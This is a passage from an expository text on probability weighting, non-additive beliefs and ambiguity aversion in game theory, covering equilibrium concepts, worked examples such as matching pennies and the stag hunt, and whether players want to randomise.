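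| Large plant | 12 | 5 | 0 | 5.67 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Supply the rival | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.00 | 3.44 | 6.56 |

Both plants earn the most when the rival's output is low, so low output has a decision weight of 1/9. Medium output has weight 3/9 and high output 5/9. The firm therefore values the plants as an expected-value firm would if it believed these weights were the probabilities.

Unlike the firm's other actions, the contract pays most when the rival produces most. A firm that transforms its payoffs now gives high output the weight 1/9 and low output 5/9, and values the contract at 3.44. A firm that transforms its belief keeps the probability 5/9 on high output. Its exaggerated fear of high output makes the contract more attractive, so it values the contract at 6.56 and signs it.

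The general result follows from the formula for decision weights. Suppose the unknown's values can be ordered so that every action's payoff is at least as high at each value as at the next. A value's decision weight depends only on its own probability and the total probability of the values ranked above it, and both are then the same for every action. The weights therefore form one probability distribution, and each action's value is its expected payoff under that distribution. Ties do not affect this, since tied values have the same combined weight in either order. First-price auctions satisfy the condition because a lower rival bid never reduces the payoff from a bid no higher than the bidder's valuation.

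The result can fail if two actions rank the values in opposite orders. Suppose there are two values, and the first has probability p. The first value's weight is w(p) for an action whose payoff is higher at that value than at the other, and 1 − w(1 − p) for an action whose payoff is lower. The two weights are equal only if w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1. When w is strictly convex, this sum is below 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

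Matching pennies is the simplest case. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, while the other wins if they differ. Let a win pay 1 and a loss 0, and suppose a player with w(p) = p² thinks her opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails. Winning then has weight 1/4 whichever side she shows, so she would accept a sure 0.4 instead of playing. No single belief can produce these weights, because it would have to give heads and tails a probability of 1/4 each, and the two must sum to 1. An expected-value player would never accept the 0.4, whatever her belief, because she must think one side at least 50% likely and can therefore expect at least 0.5 from the game.

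In Safe or Risky, Row's payoffs meet the condition and Column's do not. Safe always pays Row 1 and Risky pays more against Left, so a Row player with w(p) = p² behaves like an expected-value player who believes the chance of Left is q² instead of q. Column wins with Left against Safe and with Right against Risky. If he transforms his payoffs, he is indifferent when w(p) = w(1 − p), where p is the chance of Risky, so Row still plays Risky half the time in equilibrium. If he transforms his belief, he is indifferent at p ≈ 0.71 when he applies w to the chance of Risky, and at p ≈ 0.29 when he applies it to the chance of Safe. Row's actions have no natural order, so the choice of which chance to transform is arbitrary.

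### Beliefs that do not add up

The two weights of 1/4 can count as a belief if beliefs need not be probabilities. A capacity ν assigns each event a number, 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never gives an event less than it gives any part of that event. It need not be additive. In matching pennies, heads and tails have capacity 1/4 each, and "heads or tails" has capacity 1. The mathematician Gustave Choquet supplied the matching notion of an average. For payoffs that are never negative, the Choquet integral is

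```
V = ∫ ν(payoff > x) dx     (x from 0 upwards)
```

If ν(A) = w(P(A)) for every event A, where P is an ordinary probability, this is the dual-theory value. So the same belief works for all actions, as long as it is allowed to be non-additive.

Schmeidler (1989) introduced this way of valuing uncertain options for cases in which people do not know the probabilities. *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1994) gives a version of the standard example, Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one. If they assigned probabilities to the colours in the unknown urn, both would have to be below 1/2, which is impossible because they must sum to 1. A capacity of 0.4 for each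 colour describes these preferences without contradiction. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion or uncertainty aversion.

Schmeidler's axioms keep independence only among comonotonic options, whose payoffs never rank two states of the world in opposite orders. This is the same-ranking condition again, and the reason is hedging, as with Yaari's mixtures. At even odds, a player with w(p) = p² values a bet of 1 on heads at 1/4 and a bet of 1 on tails at 1/4. Holding half of each bet pays a sure 1/2, while two half-bets on heads still pay nothing on tails. The sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for unknown probabilities, requires that a payoff two gambles share in some event never affects the choice between them. *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* (Wakker, 1996) shows that if this principle holds for all gambles,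 not just comonotonic ones, every version of rank-dependent utility that then had axioms reduces to expected utility. The theory therefore departs from expected utility only when ranks change. Wakker also reports that an experiment he ran with others on this point, using known probabilities, found no general improvement over expected utility.

Capacities are more general than weighting functions. Wakker (1990) proved in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical* that, when objective probabilities exist, a player who values gambles by a Choquet integral respects stochastic dominance exactly when her capacity is a nondecreasing transformation of those probabilities. Without given probabilities, her capacity may not be a transformation of any probability.

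### The worst case over a set of probabilities

When w is convex, the player's value equals the lowest expected payoff over the core, which is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least its capacity. Schmeidler showed this for the Choquet integral of a convex capacity, as Eichberger and Kelsey (2013) recount in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*.

The proof is short when the capacity comes from a convex w. Any distribution in the core gives the event "payoff > x" at least its capacity for every x, so its expected payoff is at least V. The decision weights give an expected payoff of exactly V, so it remains to show that they belong to the core. For any event A, the weight of each state in A is the rise in w over an interval that starts at the total probability of all better states and is as long as the state's probability. If only the better states in A counted, each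 interval would start at the same point or lower, and a convex w would rise by no more. The rises over these shifted intervals add up to w(P(A)), the capacity of A, so the decision weights give A at least its capacity.

In Safe or Risky, suppose that Column plays Left with probability 1/3 and that Row has w(p) = p². Left then has capacity 1/9 and Right 4/9. A probability r of Left is in the core if r ≥ 1/9 and 1 − r ≥ 4/9, so r ranges from 1/9 to 5/9. Risky gives 3 against Left and 0 against Right, so its worst case is r = 1/9, where its expected payoff is 1/3. An action with these payoffs reversed would have its worst case at r = 5/9, where its expected payoff is 4/3. Safe gives 1 at every r. The worst-case probability depends on the action, so no single belief gives the right value for every action.

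A concave w reverses the inequalities, and V becomes the highest expected payoff over the distributions that give each event a probability of at most its capacity. With w(p) = √p, the capacities of Left and Right are about 0.58 and 0.82, so r lies between about 0.18 and 0.58. Row values Risky at its highest expected payoff in this range, 3 × 0.58, or about 1.73.

The set of probabilities need not reflect uncertainty about the true probabilities. A player with w(p) = p² who is certain that a coin is fair still behaves as if the chance of heads could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and this range comes from w alone. Some risk measures instead take the worst case over all probabilities, with a penalty for implausible ones.

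A player who is neither a pure pessimist nor a pure optimist can combine the two cases. Eichberger and Kelsey use the formula

```
V = (1 − δ) × expected payoff + δα × worst payoff + δ(1 − α) × best payoff
```

where δ measures how much ambiguity the player perceives and α how pessimistically she responds to it. If every payoff has positive probability, this is the value given by a weighting function that jumps up just above 0, rises in a straight line and jumps again at 1. With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the earlier lottery that pays 0, 10 or 30 with a mean of 12.5 is worth 13.

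### Equilibrium without a single probability

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's belief matches what the others do. This requirement keeps its meaning when players transform known probabilities. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row knows q and applies w only when she values her lotteries. A belief in the form of a capacity or a set of probabilities has no single number to compare with q, so theories of games under ambiguity need another definition of a correct belief.

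In *Nash Equilibrium Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Dow and Werlang (1994) require only that every action in the support of a player's belief be a best response for the opponent. They define the support as a smallest set of actions whose complement has capacity zero. In two-player games, such an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty aversion. Players in it can choose maximin strategies, the ones with the best worst case, even when no chain of reasoning about the opponent's rationality supports that choice.

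Eichberger and Kelsey (1994), in *Non-additive beliefs and game theory*, extended the idea to any number of players. In their model, a player has an ordinary probability P over the others' actions but only a degree of confidence γ, between 0 and 1, in that probability. Every event A except the certain one has capacity γP(A), and an action is worth γ times its expected payoff plus 1 − γ times its worst payoff. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they add (1 − γ)/γ times an action's worst payoff to each of that action's payoffs. Expected-value players in the altered game rank actions as the ambiguity-averse players do in the original, so Nash's theorem applies.

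Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If each expects the other to hunt stag, but with confidence γ, stag is worth 3γ, so below γ = 2/3 both switch to hare, their maximin strategy. A weighting function cannot produce this switch, because it leaves impossible events at zero and w(1) = 1, so stag is still worth 3 when the partner is sure to hunt it. With a capacity, an action that nobody expects the opponent to play can still lower the value of one's own. Rothe, an economist at the London School of Economics, reached the same formula by treating 1 − γ as the probability that the opponent is not rational and therefore unpredictable.

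Lo objects that such concepts demand too little. In any two-player game, complete ignorance on both sides satisfies Dow and Werlang's definition, and the players need to know nothing about each other's beliefs or rationality. Lo represents a belief as a set of probabilities and requires every strategy that any of them allows to be a best response. He also lets players hedge by mixing, whereas Dow and Werlang's players choose among pure actions. His definition restricts beliefs so much that, with two players, every such equilibrium contains a Nash equilibrium to which the players' choices are also best responses. Someone who sees the game played once therefore cannot tell ambiguity-averse players from ordinary ones. Eichberger and Kelsey see this closeness to Nash equilibrium as a drawback of stricter definitions, because they want a theory that can explain departures from it. The mathematics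 does not settle this disagreement about how much an equilibrium should determine what players believe.

Lo's approach has more effect when payoffs also depend on chance. In a variant of his prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 4 if both cooperate. If only the first defects, he gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If only the second defects, he gets 10 on tails and 0 on heads. When the players share one probability for heads, at least one of them expects 5 or more from defecting, so they don't both cooperate. If both think only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, each values defection at 3 and both cooperate. They also both cooperate with a fair coin and w(p) = p², because each then values defection at 2.5.

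Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, builds the vagueness of beliefs into the description of the game and proves a general existence result. He defines the support of a belief as the set of actions that have positive capacity on their own, and this set can be empty. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013) address a different difficulty, caused by optimism. Even slight optimism gives every action of the opponent positive capacity, so a support defined by capacity no longer separates the actions a player expects from those she merely hopes for. They therefore set aside the player's attitude to ambiguity and use only the underlying set of probability distributions, counting an action as expected if every distribution in the set gives it positive probability.

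The usual fixed-point proofs that an equilibrium exists also fail when players are optimistic. Eichberger and Kelsey use a different proof, for games in which a higher action becomes more attractive to a player when the others choose higher actions. If higher actions also benefit the other players, more optimism raises everyone's equilibrium action. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the partner to go for hare still values stag at 3δ(1 − α), and if this exceeds 2, both hunt stag.

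### Mistake or taste

A convex w can describe someone who thinks the odds are worse than they are, or someone who knows the odds and minds bad results more. The two readings have different consequences in equilibrium. Row with w(p) = p² is indifferent between Safe and Risky when 3q² = 1, so Column plays Left about 58% of the time. If w is a taste, Row knows this and knows that Risky earns 1.73 on average, but she still finds it no better than a sure 1, so more experience gives her no reason to change. If w is a mistake, she thinks Column plays Left one time in three, and watching him play would correct her. She would then always choose Risky, Column would move to Right, and the only equilibrium with correct beliefs would again have q = 1/3. For a player in Column's position, no single wrong probability could represent the mistake, because his two actions need different ones.

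Schmeidler and Machina (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, gave the taste interpretation a foundation by deriving a person's probabilities from her choices without assuming expected utility. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, go further by letting w vary with the source of uncertainty while keeping beliefs additive. A manager may think parts from a local and a foreign supplier are equally likely to fail and still prefer the local one, because she weights the same probabilities more pessimistically for the foreign one. If people treat a human opponent as a different source from a pair of dice, a weighting function measured with lotteries may not carry over to games.

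Experiments with stated probabilities suggest that people weight probabilities because of their tastes, not because they misjudge the chances. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, note that a subject who is told an event has a 3% chance and acts as if it had 7% has not misjudged the chance. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, likewise conclude that the choices they measured reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability. Games differ because nobody tells players what their opponents will do. Armantier and Treich (2009), in *Subjective Probabilities in Games*, asked bidders in first-price auctions to estimate their chances of winning. The bidders underestimated them and bid too high. After feedback on their predictions,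 they predicted better and overbid significantly less, as we would expect if mistaken beliefs led them to overbid, since better predictions would not have reduced a taste for safety.

Barseghyan and colleagues use the ranking condition to test whether insurance customers weight probabilities or misjudge them. With one possible loss, all policies rank the outcomes alike, so both explanations fit the data equally well. With two possible losses, the ranking depends on the deductibles, the amounts the customer pays before the insurer does. In their simulation, a loss with a 9% chance has a weight of about 0.15 if it would cost the customer more than the other loss and about 0.04 if it would cost less. This jump makes customers who weight probabilities more likely to choose equal deductibles. The two deductibles had a correlation of 0.70 across 5,000 simulated customers who weighted probabilities,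 against 0.05 for customers who misjudged the risks. The best-fitting misjudgement model could not reproduce this pattern. Because the data were simulated, they show only that the test can work.

Matching pennies allows a similar test. Suppose the player can swap the game for a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability of 0.4. If she has a mistaken but additive belief, she refuses, because she thinks at least one side of the coin wins at least half the time. If she believes the odds are even and applies the same w to both options, she also refuses, because w(0.5) exceeds w(0.4). If her belief about the opponent is non-additive, with a capacity of 0.3 for each side, she takes the ticket. The experimenter doesn't need to know which side she thinks is more likely. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalises this test to sets of events whose unknown probabilities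 cancel out, so that attitudes to ambiguity can be measured without first measuring beliefs.

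## Effective payoffs and best responses in a game

### From a belief to a best response

A dual-theory player who has an ordinary probability belief about the others can find her best action in five steps.

1. She assigns a probability to each combination of actions the others might take.
2. For each of her own actions, she lists the money she would get against every combination. This gives her one lottery per action.
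3. She ranks the payoffs of each lottery from best to worst.
4. She gives each payoff its decision weight.
5. She multiplies each payoff by its weight and adds the results.

The sum is the action's effective payoff, and the player's best responses are the actions with the highest effective payoff. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Phade and Anantharam, 2018) sets out the same calculation for players who also measure money as gains and losses from a reference point.

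In the game Safe or Risky, suppose Row has w(p) = p² and thinks Column is equally likely to play Left or Right. Safe gives 1 in both cases, so its effective payoff is 1. Risky gives 3 with probability 1/2, which has a decision weight of 1/4, so its effective payoff is 0.75. She plays Safe, although Risky gives 1.5 on average. The table shows Risky's effective payoff for three Row players and several probabilities of Left.

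| Chance of Left | w = p² | w = p | w = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 2.70 | 2.85 |

### Why a fixed payoff table is not enough

Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, remark that expected utility fits game theory unusually well, which is easy to miss because money has to be converted into payoffs only once. With a weighting function, the conversion depends on the player's belief about what Column will do. For an expected-value player to value Risky at 3q², where q is the chance of Left, the cell for Risky against Left would have to contain 3q, which is 1.5 when q is 1/2 and 2.7 when q is 0.9. The entry would then depend on Column's behaviour, which the table is supposed to help predict.

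In a game this small, a fixed payoff table can still reproduce Row's choices. With w(p) = p², she switches to Risky when q exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.577. An expected-utility player with square-root utility, whose table has 1.73 in place of 3, switches at the same value of q, so their choices between Safe and Risky cannot distinguish them.

Adding 1 to all of Row's payoffs makes the two players switch at different points. Safe now pays 2, and Risky pays 4 or 1. The dual-theory player still switches at 0.577, because every effective payoff rises by 1. The square-root player now switches at 0.41, because she is less averse to the gamble when it guarantees at least 1. Therefore, no single utility function for money can describe the dual-theory player in both games.

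### Solving Safe or Risky

If Column is risk-neutral and Row always takes a definite action, Row's equilibrium mix describes Column's uncertainty about which action Row will take. Whether Row would want a random device to choose for her is a separate question. Keskin's *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* (2016) introduced equilibria for players who weight probabilities. In the version that Phade and Anantharam use, a player's mix may include only actions with the highest effective payoff, given the others' mixes.

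In equilibrium, Row plays Risky half the time, as before, so that Column is indifferent. Row is indifferent when 3w(q) = 1, so w(q) = 1/3.

| Row's weighting function | Chance of Left | Average money from Risky | Row's average money |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² (averse) | 0.577 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| p (neutral) | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| √p (seeking) | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Row earns (1 + 3q)/2 on average, because she plays each action half the time. Both actions have an effective payoff of 1 in every row of the table, so the three players earn different amounts but value their positions equally. Column earns 1/2 on average against each of them.

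In *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (2017), Phade and Anantharam prove that if each of a player's two actions is strictly better against a different one of the opponent's two moves, then for each w exactly one mixing probability for the opponent makes her indifferent. Games like Safe or Risky, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, then have one mixed equilibrium and no pure one. If both players want to match, or both want to mismatch, the game has two pure equilibria and one mixed.

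With an inverse-S weighting function, the direction of the effect depends on the prize. Suppose Row uses Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.61, which crosses the diagonal close to 1/3. When Risky pays 3, Column therefore plays Left about 33% of the time, almost exactly as he would against a risk-neutral Row. If Risky pays 20, he plays Left less than 1% of the time, compared with 5% against a risk-neutral Row. If it pays 1.25, he plays Left 95% of the time instead of 80%.

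### Why the cautious player earns more

Suppose Column kept playing Left a third of the time against the risk-averse Row. She would always choose Safe, so Column would do better by always playing Left, and she would then switch to Risky. Play can settle only when Column plays Left often enough that she values Risky and Safe equally. The more she dislikes risk, the more often Column must play Left. She earns more money on average because Left pays her 3 instead of 0 when she plays Risky and doesn't change her payoff when she plays Safe. All of the gain comes from Column's adjustment, since both actions earn 1 on average if Column plays Left a third of the time. The gain also requires Column to know how cautious she is, or to learn it from her play.

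Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, give a condition under which this holds more generally for expected-utility players. If a player prefers the same move from her opponent whichever action she takes, her average monetary payoff in the mixed equilibrium rises with her risk aversion, whatever the opponent's payoffs are.

The argument carries over to weighting functions. Suppose one action pays a against Left and b against Right, the other pays c against Left and d against Right, and a > c ≥ d > b. The player is indifferent when

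```
w(q) = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)
```

The right-hand side does not depend on w, so a player with a lower w needs a higher q. A higher q raises the average money from the first action and never lowers the average from the second.

Risk aversion can lower a player's average payoff if her two actions do best against different moves by the opponent. Suppose Row's alternative to Risky pays 1 against Left and 2 against Right. A risk-neutral Row is indifferent at q = 1/2, where both actions average 1.5. With w(p) = p², she is indifferent at q ≈ 0.618, where Risky averages 1.85 and the alternative 1.38. Her overall average then depends on how often she plays each action, which Column's payoffs determine. She averages 1.62 if she plays Risky half the time and 1.43 if she plays it a tenth of the time. She does worse than a risk-neutral Row if she plays Risky less than a quarter of the time.

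Engelmann and Steiner calculate that if all eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, risk aversion raises a player's average monetary payoff in more than three-quarters of the games that have a mixed equilibrium. For some of these games, they prove this only for small degrees of risk aversion. They contrast this with bargaining, where the more cautious party fears disagreement more and so gets a worse deal. They assume that people play the mixed equilibrium even in games that also have pure ones. This is hard to defend for coordination games, where a small change in beliefs moves both players towards a pure equilibrium.

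### Pure equilibria without chance moves

If no payoff depends on chance, the money game and the game with effective payoffs have the same pure equilibria for any increasing w. When the other players do not randomise, each of a player's own actions gives her a sure amount of money. Because w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, the effective payoff of a sure amount is the amount itself, so her best actions are the ones that pay the most, whatever her attitude to risk. Randomising cannot help her, because the highest amount for certain is at least as good as any lottery over it and lower amounts.

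Phade and Anantharam credit this result to Keskin, and Metzger and Rieger also reach it. *On prospects and games* (Di Gaetano, Greco and Rindone, 2013) studies two-by-two games in which players apply w to the probability of each final outcome, which depends on their own mixed strategy as well as the other player's. Dominant actions, which are best whatever the other player does, remain dominant in these games, and the pure equilibria that result from them remain equilibria. The mixed equilibria can move or disappear.

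Attitudes to risk still affect which pure equilibrium people are likely to reach. In a stag hunt, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hunting hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria for every w. But a hunter with w(p) = p² hunts stag only if she is at least 82% sure that her partner will, compared with 67% for a risk-neutral hunter and 44% for one with w(p) = √p.

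### When payoffs depend on chance

Suppose two partners each choose between effort and a safe job that pays 2 whatever the other does. Effort pays nothing unless both choose it, in which case their project pays each of them 4 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. Joint effort is worth 2.8 on average, so it is an equilibrium for risk-neutral partners. With w(p) = p², the effective payoff of joint effort is 4 × 0.49 = 1.96, so each partner prefers the safe job even if the other is certain to choose effort. Joint effort is then no longer an equilibrium, and both take the safe job. This happens for any w with w(0.7) below 1/2.

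Risk-seeking can create an equilibrium in the same way. If the project succeeds only 30% of the time, joint effort is worth 1.2 on average, so risk-neutral partners avoid it. Partners with w(p) = √p value it at 2.19, which makes joint effort an equilibrium.

The earlier result fails because the partners' payoffs are no longer certain. Metzger and Rieger represent chance as an extra player, "nature", whose payoffs are all zero. Nature always mixes, so each partner faces a lottery even when both take definite actions.

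Writing the effective payoff of joint effort, 1.96, into the table as if it were certain gives the right pure equilibria. It can give the wrong answer when a partner is unsure what the other will do, because the two uncertainties combine into one lottery. Suppose a partner cares only about the average of the worst half of cases, so that w(p) = max(0, 2p − 1), and she thinks the other will make the effort with probability 0.8. The project then pays with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and effort is worth 4 × 0.12 = 0.48. Working from the table, she would value joint effort at 1.6 and multiply by w(0.8) = 0.6, giving 0.96. With w(p) = p² the two methods agree here, because the square of a product is the product of the squares.

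Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, prove a related result for players who average over everyone's mixed strategies and are cautious only about uncertainty from outside the game. In their example, matching the other player's action pays 1 in one state of the world and mismatching pays 1 in the other. The first state's probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and each player judges by the worst case. A table of risk-adjusted payoffs then has 0.3 in every cell, so mixing appears to bring no gain. But a player who mixes evenly has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states, so her worst case is 0.5.

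When payoffs are random, a curved value function can also remove equilibria, even without probability weighting. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2025) studies players who benefit when their total consumption is close to a target. Each also pays for what she consumes, plus a random charge proportional to her shortfall from her own target. Risk-neutral players with the same costs care only about the total, so any way of dividing it among them is an equilibrium, giving infinitely many. If they share an exponential risk-averse value function, each also cares about her own exposure to the random charge, and only one equilibrium remains, in which everyone misses her own target by the same amount.

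### Several opponents

If a player has two or more opponents, the joint distribution of their actions determines the lottery she faces for each of her own actions. Some models instead weight each opponent's probabilities separately and multiply the results, which gives different effective payoffs.

Suppose a project pays you 6 if both of your partners join, 3 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Each joins with probability 1/2, independently, and your weighting function is w(p) = p². The table compares three ways of weighting the outcomes. The second column of weights uses each partner's decision weights, 1/4 for joining and 3/4 for not joining, and multiplies them across partners. The last column applies w directly to each partner's probabilities, which gives 1/4 for joining and 1/4 for not joining, and multiplies the results across partners.

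| Outcome | Probability | Joint weighting | Separate decision weights | Separate w of each probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 8/16 | 8/16 | 6/16 | 2/16 |
| 0 | 4/16 | 7/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| Value of the project | 3.00 | 1.875 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

If you could earn a sure 1.7 elsewhere, you would join the project under joint weighting but refuse it under either form of separate weighting.

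The gap widens with more partners. Suppose there are 100, and the project pays 6 times the fraction who join. That fraction is very likely to be near one half, so joint weighting values the project at about 2.83, close to its mean of 3. Separate decision weights still value it at 1.5. Joint weighting would give the same value if the partners always acted alike, since the project would then pay 6 or nothing with equal chances. Joint weighting takes into account whether opponents act independently, which matters a great deal to a cautious player, but separate decision weights do not when payoffs add up across opponents in this way.

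Metzger and Rieger use only joint weighting for the rank-dependent theory, but allow either joint or separate weighting for the older theory, which weights each outcome's probability by itself. *Load Shifting in the Smart Grid* (Wang, Saad and colleagues, 2015) uses separate weighting in a game where electricity customers choose the hour at which to start moving their demand away from the peak. Each customer applies Prelec's function to every other customer's probabilities and multiplies the results, but leaves her own unweighted.

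Wang and colleagues note that such weights need not sum to 1. They sum to about 0.39 with Prelec's function at α = 0.65 and ten opponents who each mix evenly between two actions. The total is the same for all of a player's own actions, so the shortfall alone does not change which action looks best to her. But it distorts comparisons with options outside the game. If one of her actions gave her a payoff of 3 against every combination of her opponents' actions, she would value it at 1.16 and would prefer a sure 2 from outside the game.

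## Whether a player wants to randomise

So far Row has always taken a definite action in Safe or Risky, but she could instead toss a coin to decide. Because of the independence axiom, an expected-utility player who likes both actions equally doesn't care whether she picks one or tosses the coin, but a player with a nonlinear w usually does.

### How the shape of w decides

Suppose Row can commit to doing whatever a random device selects (committed mixing). If she has w(p) = p² and Column plays Left 57.7% of the time, Safe and Risky are each worth 1 to her. If a fair coin chooses between them, she faces a lottery that pays 3 with probability 0.289, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.211. Her chance of getting at least 1 is 0.789, so the lottery is worth 0.789² + 2 × 0.289², or about 0.789. She would therefore give up as much as 0.21 to avoid the coin toss.

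If Row has w(p) = √p, she is indifferent between her two actions when Column plays Left with probability 1/9. If she then tosses a fair coin to choose between them, she gets at least 1 with probability 5/9 and gets 3 with probability 1/18. She values this at √(5/9) + 2√(1/18) ≈ 1.217, more than the 1 she assigns to either action alone.

The difference comes from the formula for V, which multiplies each step up in payoff by w applied to the chance of getting at least that much. Mixing two lotteries averages those chances. If w is convex, w of an average is at most the average of the two values of w, so the mix is worth no more than the average value of the two lotteries. If w is concave, the mix is worth at least that average. In rank-dependent utility, the utility function changes the sizes of the steps but not their signs, so the attitude to mixing depends on w alone.

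Crawford describes these attitudes with two terms from consumer theory. Preferences are quasiconvex if a mix of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two, and quasiconcave if it is never worse than the worse one. He compares a player with quasiconcave preferences to a shopper who likes variety. Betweenness requires both, so every mix ranks between the two lotteries it combines.

The two kinds of player also respond differently to changes in Column's behaviour. The averse Row never uses the coin, and switches from always Safe to always Risky when the chance of Left passes 0.577. The seeking Row shifts towards Risky gradually. If the chance of Left is q, her best committed mix plays Risky with probability 4q/((1 − q)(1 + 3q)) up to q = 1/3, where this probability reaches 1. She plays Risky 18% of the time when q is 0.05, 37.5% when q is 1/9 and 62.5% when q is 0.2.

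### Alice and her coin

An inverse-S function is neither convex nor concave, so a player with one may like some mixes and dislike others. Phade and Anantharam (2020) illustrate this in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* with two gambles that Prelec published in 1990. Their player, Alice, has the value function x^0.8 for money and Prelec's weighting function with α = 0.6.

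| | Chance of $30,000 | Chance of $20,000 | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 968.96 |
| Action 2 | 0.17 | 0 | 932.29 |
| Action 1 with probability 16/17, otherwise Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1,022.51 |

Alice prefers Action 1 to Action 2, but she likes the mixture better than either. The mixture lowers her chance of winning anything by one percentage point but gives her a 1% chance of $30,000, and her weighting function magnifies that 1% about eightfold. The published value for the mixture is slightly too low because it applies w to 0.32 instead of 0.33, the total chance of winning at least $20,000. The corrected value is about 1,039, which does not change the conclusion.

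Suppose Alice uses a device that selects Action 1 with probability 16/17, and the device selects Action 2. She faces a choice between 932.29 and 968.96, so she ignores the device and takes Action 1. If she foresees this, she knows she can get the mixture only if a trusted person or a machine carries out the selected action without consulting her again. Phade and Anantharam call this arrangement a black-box strategy.

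Under expected utility, players don't need the black box. A player randomises only between actions she likes equally, so she has no reason to overrule the device. A risk-seeking Row does have a reason, even though she likes Safe and Risky equally. Once the coin has landed, the action it picked is worth 1 to her, and she would rather toss again. Whether a player should take into account a risk she has already run, and so stay with her plan, matters most in games with several moves.

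A second player in the same paper, Charlie, values money linearly and has Prelec's function with α = 0.5. One of his gambles pays 4.60 or nothing with equal chances, and the other pays 3.30 or 1 with equal chances. Each is worth 2.000 to him, but an even mix of them is worth only 1.985. He therefore prefers choosing either gamble outright to tossing a coin between them, even though his w has the same general shape as Alice's.

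### Betweenness holds only for a linear w

Phade and Anantharam prove that preferences in cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's version of rank-dependent utility, satisfy betweenness only if they are expected-utility preferences.

The proof compares two lotteries over a top, a middle and a bottom payoff. The first gives the top payoff with probability P₁ and at least the middle payoff with probability P₂. The second gives the top payoff with probability Q, where P₁ < Q < P₂, and the bottom payoff otherwise. It therefore has a higher chance of the top payoff but a lower chance of at least the middle one, so for any shape of w, some choice of payoffs makes the player indifferent.

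Betweenness then requires her to be indifferent between them and every mix of the two, so the gain from the first change must cancel the loss from the second in every mix. This happens only if w always completes the same share of its rise from P₁ to Q as of its fall from P₂ to Q. For example, if w(p) = p², a sure 1 and an even chance of 4 are both worth 1. In the halfway mix, the chance of 4 is 1/4, so w has risen from 0 to 1/16, a quarter of the way to 1/4. The chance of at least 1 is 3/4, so w has fallen from 1 to 9/16, seven-twelfths of the way to 1/4. The mix therefore brings a larger share of the loss than of the gain, and is worth only 0.75.

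Applying the condition at quarters, thirds and halves shows that w(1/2) must be 1/2. The same argument works on any smaller interval, so w at the midpoint is always the average of its values at the ends. A continuous function with this property is a straight line.

The argument uses betweenness only for lotteries that the player likes equally. So for any nonlinear w, some mix of two equally good lotteries is better or worse than both, and Nash's reasoning about indifferent players fails for those lotteries. Some theories, such as Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, avoid this problem because they keep betweenness while weakening independence. The theorem implies that no weighting function can reproduce these theories except where they coincide with expected utility.

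### Which uncertainty comes first

The values above hold if Row multiplies the probability of her coin's outcome by the probability of Column's move and applies w once to the result. She might instead think about the two uncertainties one at a time.

In matching pennies, a player with w(p) = p² and an opponent who shows heads half the time values each side at 0.25. If she flips a coin to choose her side, she still wins with probability 1/2, so the mix is also worth 0.25 as a single lottery. But she could instead average over her own coin first. The mix then earns 0.5 on average whichever side the opponent shows, which removes the uncertainty his choice creates, so she values the mix at 0.5. Lo's ambiguity-averse players hedge in this way, which requires a player to treat her own coin neutrally but her opponent's equally random choice pessimistically.

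Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, study a player who evaluates the uncertainties one at a time and applies w at both stages. She replaces each later lottery with its certainty equivalent, then evaluates the earlier lottery over those sure amounts. Whether she wants to randomise depends on whether she sees herself as moving first or second.

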